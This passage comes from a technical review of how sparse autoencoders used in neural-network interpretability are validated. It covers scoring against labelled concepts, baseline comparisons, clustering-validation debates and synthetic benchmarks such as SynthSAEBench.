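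An SAE with a coverage of 0.48 could have a perfect latent for about half of the properties and nothing for the rest, or a mediocre latent for all of them, so the score doesn't show what share of the properties it found. The difference matters for discovery because someone browsing the latents would probably recognise a perfect knight detector but could easily misread a mediocre one. A validator should report how many concepts pass a stated threshold as well as the average.

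The probes serve as a ceiling because their score shows that the information is in the activations. An SAE with no good latent for a knight on f3 has therefore missed information that the probes could find. The floor is the score of an SAE trained on the untrained network. It reaches 0.27 in Othello, probably because even random weights preserve some information about which moves the transcript contains. The chess SAE is 43% of the way from floor to ceiling and the Othello SAE is 35%, although the Othello SAE has higher raw coverage.

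Scores based on labels can also reveal differences that reconstruction error and sparsity don't. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on those two measures, but the larger ones had better coverage.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions," and they had to correct for one of their own. As in the Othello work described earlier, the networks represented the board from the point of view of the player to move, with latents for "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". The researchers therefore used only activations from just before White's move, when the two descriptions mean the same thing. Otherwise, an SAE would have scored lower for describing the network correctly.

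### A supervised dictionary as the standard

Makelov and colleagues built the standard of comparison from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

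For each value of an attribute, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors form a supervised dictionary. It approximates the activation $a$ for the sentence above as:

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{single}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{single first}}$$

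The researchers checked this dictionary before using it to judge SAEs, because a poor choice of attributes would have made it an unreliable standard. To make the network treat John as Peter, they subtracted one vector and added another. More than 80% of the time, the network then gave the same answer as when they inserted the activation from a sentence that contained Peter.

They then tested SAEs in three ways, two of which do not require any latent to correspond to an attribute. One test replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how well the network still does the task. It also removes the reconstructions and keeps only what the SAE failed to capture. This measures the dictionary as a whole, so a good result doesn't show whether its latents separate one concept from another.

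The editing test comes closer to answering that question. It uses two sentences that differ in only one attribute. An algorithm may remove a few latents that are active on the first sentence and add a few that are active on the second, to bring the first sentence's activation as close as possible to the second's. It can choose different latents for every pair, and nobody has to interpret them. Because replacing the whole activation would always work, the researchers limit how many latents the algorithm may change and measure how much of the activation the edit replaces.

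The remaining test does check for meanings, but it is more flexible than a list of single names. A latent can match a name in a particular position, a group of up to ten names (30 for SAEs trained on general text), or the gender people usually associate with a name.

SAEs trained only on these sentences could be used to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the single name, though this took more changes than with the supervised dictionary. With SAEs trained on general web text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more latents. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on the task sentences with directions frozen at random. These did much worse than the ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, so the test can detect learned structure. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on general text, even though many latents in the general-text SAEs had clear interpretations,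 which shows that latents can match a label without being useful for controlling the model.

The experiment also uncovered a fault in the SAEs. At one place in the network, the activation contains both names, and both affect the answer. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many latents for the single name but few for the repeated one, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the single name's vectors, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. An SAE can therefore miss a real feature because a slightly stronger one is present at the same place. The researchers could see this only because they had labels for both names, but the fault doesn't depend on the labels, so it could also affect unlisted concepts.

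The SAEs' handling of name order is harder to interpret. This attribute has only two values, but the SAEs split it among ten or more latents with no obvious meaning. Makelov and colleagues do not automatically count this as a failure, because a two-way division may not be part of the most economical description of the network. In a toy model, they showed that an SAE with many randomly placed latents can reach a lower training loss than one with only the two correct latents. They warn that their approach risks "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree." The editing test reduces this risk, but people still choose which attributes to edit, so an SAE gets no credit for separating a fourth property of these sentences.

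### Image classes and fish anatomy

Stevens and colleagues compared a standard SAE with three other methods that don't use labels, using the 150 scene classes and ten fish parts introduced earlier. K-means assigns each image patch to one of 16,384 clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that its first few latents give a usable reconstruction on their own, which encourages those latents to represent general concepts.

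For each class, the researchers scored the latent, cluster or component that best predicted the label on training images. Mean average precision is the average precision defined earlier, averaged over all classes. Purity is the share of the 16 highest-valued patches that belong to the class. Coverage here is the share of classes with an average precision of at least 0.3, whereas in the chess study it was an average F1.

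| Method and images | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, scenes | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA, scenes | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Standard SAE, scenes | 0.313 | 0.748 | 0.417 |
| Matryoshka SAE, scenes | 0.319 | 0.808 | 0.450 |
| Matryoshka SAE, fish | 0.610 | 0.931 | 0.900 |

K-means had higher purity than the standard SAE but almost no coverage, because a cluster can consist almost entirely of one class and still leave out most of that class. Purity is the relevant measure for someone who will look at a handful of top examples, but in this study it would not have shown that k-means had a usable detector for almost none of the classes. The Matryoshka SAE had the best label scores of the four methods and the worst reconstruction error, 0.702 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1. PCA had the lowest error, 0.352.

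The SAE did not necessarily work better on fish, even though the fish scores are much higher than the scene scores. The two lists differ in length and difficulty, and the fish images are more alike. A random ranking also gets an average precision about equal to the concept's share of the patches, so the baseline is higher for a list of large body parts than for a list of small objects. Scores from different lists can be compared only after correcting for such differences.

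A rediscovery score also depends on the network. Coverage rose from 0.245 with the smallest version of DINOv3 to 0.430 with the middle one and 0.450 with the largest, although the larger networks' activations were harder to reconstruct. Stevens and colleagues suspect that all three learned the same concepts, because their developers trained them to imitate a single larger network. If so, the larger versions represent those concepts in a form that an SAE can separate more easily. A validator who wants to judge the tool alone therefore has to keep the network fixed.

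### SAEBench's label-based metrics

For language models, the most comprehensive set of such tests comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and applied eight metrics. Two of these, reconstruction and the quality of automatic descriptions, need no list of concepts. The other six do:

| Metric | What the test does | Example of labelled concepts |
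|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Finds the one, two or five latents that differ most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on them | Profession, sentiment, news topic |
| Absorption | Looks for words where the main latent for a letter is weak and other latents make up for it | "Starts with S" |
| RAVEL | Changes latents to alter one fact about an entity and checks that other facts stay the same | Paris moves to Japan but still speaks French |
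| Spurious correlation removal | Switches off latents for an unwanted cue and measures whether a biased classifier improves | Gender in a classifier for professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switches off the latents for one class and measures the effect on classifiers for every class | Professions, product categories |
| Unlearning | Pushes selected latents below zero to remove knowledge of one subject and checks that other knowledge survives | Hazardous biology |

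Sparse probing with one latent is the closest to a rediscovery test. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The other metrics measure more than whether a latent matches a concept. Suppose one latent detects female biographies well, but several others also carry information about gender. The SAE would get full marks on sparse probing, but switching off that one latent would leave a biased classifier biased. To do well on spurious correlation removal, an SAE must concentrate nearly all its information about gender in a few latents and keep information about profession out of them.

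Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found that SAEs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably score better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed somewhat worse than the leading designs but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal at the usual levels of sparsity. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. The researchers attribute this to the model, which may represent concepts such as professions only weakly. This is another reason to check first that the network represents the listed concepts.

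The researchers say that metrics that need labels "examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents." For example, thirty-five tasks with one latent each involve at most 35 latents, or about one in 1,900 in their largest SAEs. The score would be the same whether the other latents represented unlisted concepts or nothing at all. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the metrics can reliably distinguish good SAEs from bad ones even on the listed concepts.

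### Contests with simple baselines

In other studies, researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Where the SAEs did worse, the details show how labels, latents and descriptions fail to match one another. As argued earlier, doing worse on such a task does not show that an SAE is a bad discovery tool.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on a model's activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and tested it on new data. They then repeated the process with classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents added to the options. They ended up choosing an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance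 fell slightly. SAEs also gave no advantage when the tasks were made harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

The SAE classifiers' win rate depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. When both sides used only a text's last token, SAE classifiers won 2.2% of the time. When only the SAE classifiers could use every token, they won 19.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the baselines a good way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. They point out that even a dictionary of the network's true features might help little on such tasks, since ordinary classifiers already do well.

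Some of their single latents scored well without tracking the concept they appeared to match. The researchers measured classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random input with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it responds to the English words. Another latent separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with one. Someone comparing only scores would have concluded that the SAE had rediscovered the concept of AI authorship.

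*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering with 500 concepts for each of four sets of SAEs. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and detection was scored by AUC. For steering, a language model rated how fluent the output was, how well it followed the instruction and how well it included the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
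|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAEs' own latents. Every concept on the list therefore had a latent, which should have helped the SAEs, but their scores also depended on the descriptions being right. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the poor results are partly due to the descriptions, which tend to mention particular words and miss more abstract concepts. This is a serious weakness for discovery, because someone searching for unlisted concepts has no labelled examples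 and has to rely on descriptions. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports the view that bad descriptions limited the SAEs' performance. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts, such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags using a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. On the AxBench measure, steering with these latents scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute, had far outperformed SAEs in the original study.

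This changes the assessment of some latents more than that of SAEs overall. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, left out tags with fewer than 50 posts, and used these concepts instead of the original AxBench list. They suggest that the 50-post minimum may have favoured popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to learn. Their result shows that an SAE can contain good latents with bad descriptions, but not how many of its latents are good. For images, *SwordBench* (2026) reports that SAEs do not often yield cleaner concept directions than linear probes, despite theoretical reasons to expect that they would.

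### Real concepts counted as mistakes

All of these tests score a tool by its agreement with a list, so an incomplete list can make correct output look wrong. Suppose a tool reports 150 real concepts, but only 50 are on the list. If every unlisted concept counts as an error, the tool's precision is 50/150, or 33%, although its false discovery share is zero. A second tool that finds nothing new, reporting the same 50 listed concepts and ten meaningless ones, gets a higher precision of 50/60, or 83%.

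If the 50 matches are genuine, the first tool's precision of one third means that at most two thirds of its output can be false. The actual share depends on how many of the 100 unmatched concepts are false, so the validator has to check a random sample of them directly.

Coverage in the chess study partly avoids this error, because extra latents do not lower it. But a latent that fits an unlisted concept can still score poorly. For example, a latent may exactly match "a knight on f3 that protects the king", which is not on the list. Scored against the listed concept "a knight on f3", it gets a low F1 because it misses most such knights. Its F1 for the listed concept falls as it fits the unlisted one more closely.

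Labels can also be wrong about the concepts they cover. One of the tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues asks whether English sentences are grammatical. They found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but had an AUC of only 0.76. Many sentences on which it disagreed with the labels turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. (In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13%.) On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the latent did considerably better than an ordinary classifier trained on the original labels. Labelling errors partly explain its low AUC. A simple classifier could also have revealed these errors, so the example isn't a particular success for SAEs, but it shows why a validator should read a sample of the disagreements before counting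 them as failures.

### Choosing tools that agree with the list

A list becomes less informative once researchers use it to choose a tool. Suppose each of 200 SAEs has a 60% chance of finding any given concept, whether or not it is listed. On a list of 50 concepts, they will find 30 on average, but the luckiest SAE will typically find about 39. A researcher who publishes that SAE with its score of 78% overstates its recovery rate by 18 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the SAEs succeed and fail independently. The overstatement is smaller if they tend to find the same concepts or if the list is longer.

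The remedy is to score the tool on concepts that played no part in choosing it. Jørgensen and Hansen did something similar with their method for labelling latents. They tuned its settings on seven Stack Exchange forums and one layer of the network, then also tested it on four other forums and another layer. Related concepts should stay on the same side of the split, because an SAE that happens to suit "baseball" will probably also suit "basketball".

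Related concepts also make a comparison look more certain than it is. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares a new SAE design with an ordinary one on 113 labelled tasks, handles this well by grouping the tasks into 60 families and resampling whole families to calculate the uncertainty. The new design's average AUC was lower by 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.007. It did worse overall in all ten repetitions, each with a different random seed. But it did better in 29 of the 60 families, so which design looks better could easily depend on which concepts were on the list.

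Splitting the list does not help if all of its concepts share a trait that favours one design. Most concepts in these benchmarks are broad categories, such as professions, languages and kinds of object. Matryoshka SAEs do well on them, possibly because their training encourages the first latents to represent general concepts. This could also help them find unlisted concepts that are broad, but the scores are little help in choosing a design for finding narrow ones, such as a small mark that distinguishes two subspecies. If researchers keep only the designs with the best benchmark scores, they could end up with tools that are good at finding what people already label, even if nobody trains on the labels.

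### The dispute over class labels in clustering

Clustering researchers have argued about the same problem for much longer. They often run rediscovery tests on datasets made for classification. These datasets usually assign every object to a class, so an algorithm loses points for each outlier it correctly leaves ungrouped.

*Ground truth clustering is not the optimum clustering* (2023) shows how poorly labels can describe the data. One of its datasets describes dermatology patients in six labelled classes. The silhouette score measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The labelled classes score −0.03, while six computed clusters score 0.29. The two groupings barely agree, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.03, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for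 Comparing Clustering Approaches* makes this index easier to interpret by scrambling part of the true labels in a collection of datasets and measuring the remaining agreement. In those datasets, a value below 0.05 corresponds to scrambling more than 80% of the labels.

The compact clusters are not necessarily better than the classes. If the classes are diagnoses, a doctor who wants to distinguish diseases has no use for clusters that ignore them. On Hennig's view, a score against class labels makes sense when the purpose is to recover those classes. But a discovery tool is usually meant to find other divisions as well.

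The strict view of labels is still common. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) adopts what it calls the standard setting, in which the classes "capture all meaningful structure" and any finer division is needless complexity. Under that assumption, splitting one disease into two real subtypes counts as a mistake by the algorithm. Biologists face the same difficulty when they compare clusters of cells with known cell types.

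Scoring against labels has a good practical justification. *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (2013) considers data that people have grouped themselves, in a way the intended users would have been happy for the algorithm to produce. The researcher treats this grouping as ideal. Despite the weaknesses of this approach, the paper concludes that comparisons with labels are usually more reliable than scores computed from the data alone. Experience with SAEs supports this, since reconstruction error and sparsity can favour a dictionary with the wrong directions.

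Labels also matter when nobody needs the labelled concepts, because a tool that misses obvious concepts is suspect. If linear probes can read nearly every piece on a chessboard but an SAE has no good latent for any of them, the SAE's user should want an explanation before trusting its less familiar output. The explanation may be harmless, as with "my king" and "the white king", but it needs independent evidence.

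This defence justifies using a list to reject bad tools more than using it to rank good ones. A researcher can discard an SAE with a chess coverage of 0.11, because it does no better than one trained on an untrained network. But someone looking for unlisted concepts should use other evidence to choose between SAEs with coverages of 0.45 and 0.48.

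## Testing on generated data whose features are all known

Researchers don't need a list of labelled concepts if they generate the data themselves. They choose a set of features, write a program that combines them into artificial activations, and train the tool on the result. Because they know every feature, they can count exactly how many the tool missed. The features can be directions with no name or meaning, so the test doesn't favour concepts that people already label. But researchers still have to decide what form a feature takes, and that decision can reflect their expectations.

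### The 2022 toy experiments

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tested whether an SAE learns the features that generated its data or another set that fits equally well. For *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on activations built from random directions. According to *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), they used 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and generated roughly 15 million data points. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

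They scored the SAEs by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each of the $N$ true directions $d_i$, the score takes the most similar latent direction $w_j$, and then averages:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

The SAEs recovered nearly all of the features, which slightly surprised the researchers. This worked for sparsity penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries up to about eight times the true size. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) replicated the experiment with public code.

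Sharkey and colleagues could find good settings because they knew the true features. Those aren't known for a real network, so they used the generated data to look for signs of good settings that don't depend on knowing them. One was the number of dead latents, which never activate. With a suitable penalty, these appeared only once the dictionary was larger than the true set of features. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Sharkey and colleagues thought agreement peaked at the right size, but according to *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, their plot peaks at half that size.

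On a language model with 31 million parameters, by contrast, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes had much less in common. Sharkey later suspected that these SAEs had not trained for long enough, but the original report also lists other possible reasons, including noise in the activations and features that are not single, consistent directions. Anyone who builds a generator can likewise compare statistics that need no ground truth between the generated and the real data. If one differs, either the generator has left something out or the training has gone wrong.

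Sharkey and colleagues also noted that MMCS is flawed because it counts only the best latent for each feature. A dictionary with all 512 true directions and 3,584 meaningless ones would score a perfect 1, even though seven out of eight latents correspond to nothing.

### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Other researchers then built their own small generators, which made their results hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger, standard generator. Its ground truth is 16,384 features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. The program adjusts the directions slightly to reduce their overlap, but some overlap is unavoidable with about 21 features per dimension. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about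 this much in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model.

Each feature has a probability $p_i$ of being active. These probabilities follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. They range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

To decide which features are active, the program draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold:

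$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \quad \text{otherwise } z_i = 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature that should be active 5% of the time has a threshold of 1.645. The numbers share 25 random factors, so some pairs of features tend to switch on together and others tend not to. The correlation between two of the underlying numbers is weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction.

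The stronger dependencies come from a hierarchy, in which the program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which are related in the way "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. If a parent is active 20% of the time and its child should be active 5% of the time overall, the program draws the child with a probability of 25% when the parent is active, plus a correction for the one-child limit. A stronger parent also makes its active child stronger.

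Each active feature gets a strength $c_i$, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest. The activation is the sum of the active directions, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

Each activation has about 34 active features on average. The SAE trains on 200 million of these activations, without access to the feature directions or the record of which features were active. It has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

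### Matching latents to true features

A trained SAE's latents come in no particular order, so the benchmark has to pair them with features before it can score them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses one-to-one pairs. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average similarity of the pairs. With $L$ latents and $N$ features:

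$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\cos(d_i, w_j)|$$

Take three latents and three features with these similarities:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Latent B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Latent C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

There are six possible pairings. Pairing A with feature 1, its best match, B with feature 2 and C with feature 3 gives 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8. Pairing A with feature 2, B with feature 1 and C with feature 3 gives 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2. The other four pairings total 1.0 or less, so the MCC is 2.2/3, or 0.73. MMCS would be (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 0.77, because latent A can be matched to both feature 1 and feature 2.

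The benchmark's F1 score uses a looser pairing, matching each latent with the feature whose direction is closest, even if another latent has the same match. It then measures how well the latent's activity predicts that feature. In the example, A and B both match feature 1, and C matches feature 3. Suppose feature 1 is active on 100 inputs and feature 2 on 100 others. A blends the two features and is active on all 200 inputs, so its precision for feature 1 is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. If B is active on 80 of the inputs with feature 1 and nowhere else, its F1 is 0.89. If C is perfect, the average F1 is 0.85, even though no latent was scored on feature 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which reveals this gap. It is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents, which is 2/3 here.

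MCC and F1 do not measure the fraction of known features that a tool recovers. A dictionary of random directions gets an MCC of about 0.15 rather than zero, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which uses this generator to audit other benchmarks, includes an ideal SAE that has exactly the 4,096 most common features. This SAE gets an MCC and F1 of 1 even though it misses the other 12,288.

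Those missing features are the rare ones, and unlisted concepts may well be mostly rare. Because the ground truth includes the missing features, a validator can calculate what the standard scores leave out. For each frequency band, they can report the share of features whose one-to-one partner has a similarity at or above a stated threshold. In the example above, that share is two out of three with a threshold of 0.7. The calculation in the earlier section on induction uses these rates for each band.

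### How the SAE designs ranked

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs at settings that averaged between 15 and 45 active latents, with five random seeds for each setting. Two were the standard SAE and the Matryoshka SAE. The third was JumpReLU, in which each latent has a learned threshold. The fourth, BatchTopK, keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, picks the latent closest to the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains.

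Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but did poorly on both measures of recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally. Matryoshka's lead on recovery and Matching Pursuit's lead on reconstruction mostly held when the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy changed. In one exception, standard SAEs had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely.

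Knowing the true features also helped explain Matching Pursuit's results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed the data less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed it better, but its MCC and F1 fell because it was fitting the accidental overlap between features instead of learning the features. On a real network, a researcher would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

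The ranking is less secure than these checks suggest, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a very different one on the same benchmark. That study used its own training settings and measured recovery by MMCS:

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
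| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Explained variance measures reconstruction, with 1 being perfect, and *k* sets the number of active latents. Matryoshka comes last in this table. Recovery also closely tracks reconstruction here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the two diverged. Their comparison did not include plain TopK, the best design in this table, but it did include the other three. The choice of score and the training settings may each explain part of the difference. A ranking on generated data applies to designs together with their settings, so validators should test the exact configuration they plan to use.

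### Rendered images and a proof of impossibility

Researchers studying *disentangled representations* had been using data with known factors for years. They want a network to describe each image with a few numbers, each tracking a single factor such as size or colour. To test this, they render images from factors they have chosen. In the dSprites dataset, for example, simple shapes vary in size, rotation and position.

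Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can recover such factors without assumptions about the data and the method. A simple case shows why. Suppose a program draws discs whose size depends on $z_1$ and whose brightness depends on $z_2$, where both are independent, normally distributed numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define:

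$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These two numbers are also independent and have the same distribution. Another program could draw $u$ and $v$ at random, work out $z_1$ and $z_2$ from them, and produce the same discs equally often. In that program, changing $u$ alone would alter both size and brightness. The images are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the images can tell which pair of factors produced them. The proof extends this to any number of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, including distributions that a simple rotation would change.

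Assuming sparsity can settle whether to choose $z_1$ and $z_2$ or $u$ and $v$. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each zero in 90% of images, independently of each other. Then $u$ and $v$ are each zero only when both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are zero, which happens in 81% of images. A method that prefers numbers that are more often zero will therefore choose $z_1$ and $z_2$. An SAE can recover generated features because the generator makes them sparse and the SAE's training rewards sparsity.

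Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six strengths of each method's main penalty, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, the method and penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also found systematic differences in what the measures of success count as disentangled.

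One of their experiments took the settings that scored best on one dataset and compared them with a randomly chosen model. With a new random seed but the same dataset and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure differed too, which is not much better than chance. Settings transferred well only between dSprites and a version of it with coloured shapes. The experiment used image models, not SAEs, so the percentages may not apply to SynthSAEBench. But someone who uses SynthSAEBench to choose an SAE for a language model is relying on the same kind of transfer, between datasets that probably differ more than two sets of rendered images do.

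### Assumptions shared by the tool and the generator

The features in SynthSAEBench are sparse and linear, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how correlated they are, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that no one has thought to include. A generator leaves whole kinds of structure out of every feature, rather than leaving out individual concepts as a list of labelled concepts does.

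In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out which shapes of concept each SAE design can find. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from all others. A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the highest activations, so each latent is active within a wedge of directions. It keeps the same number of latents for every input, however complex the concept.

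One test used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK could explain 80% of the variation within a cluster only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimensions, so no small number of active latents suited all five.

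Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to points near a learned location. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the plane, which is not very surprising because the data consisted of clusters and SpaDE is designed to find them. In SynthSAEBench, each activation is instead the sum of about 34 features. An SAE designed for one generator could easily do badly on the other, and we could not tell from the scores alone which generator is more like a real network.

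They also trained a small language model on an artificial grammar. Parts of speech formed clusters in the model, and SpaDE's best latents detected them perfectly while ReLU and JumpReLU did worse. That supports the view that some real concepts have this shape. But the researchers chose the parts of speech in advance and studied only concepts that exclude one another. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general. They see their results as a version of Locatello and colleagues' proof that a method's assumptions have to match the structure of the data.

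### Concepts that lie on curved surfaces

The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier is neither a single direction nor a cluster. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shapes in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as temperature, colour or day, and found that the activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, or *manifolds*. When they moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

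An SAE *captures* a curve if one small group of latents can reconstruct all of it. It *shatters* the curve if each latent covers a separate stretch, such as a single weekday. *Dilution* is the intermediate case, in which many latents cover overlapping stretches and no small group can reconstruct the whole curve.

To see when SAEs capture, shatter or dilute shapes, Bhalla and colleagues generated data from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point is a sum of points from a few shapes, plus noise. SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. They shattered the shapes with fewer active latents and diluted them with more. In Llama, SAEs of five designs needed far more latents to reconstruct a concept than the number of dimensions it occupied, which is a sign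 of dilution.

The scores used in SynthSAEBench have no clear meaning for such concepts. MCC compares a latent with the true direction of its feature, but a circle has no single true direction. Seven latents that divide the week between them might all look like failures, or the validator might have to count the week as seven features. Bhalla and colleagues instead allow a limited number of latents for each concept and measure how much of the concept's variation those latents can reconstruct together.

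If a concept is curved, such as a circle, two training runs of an SAE could divide it at different points and produce different sets of latents that describe it equally well. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the SAE missed the concept.

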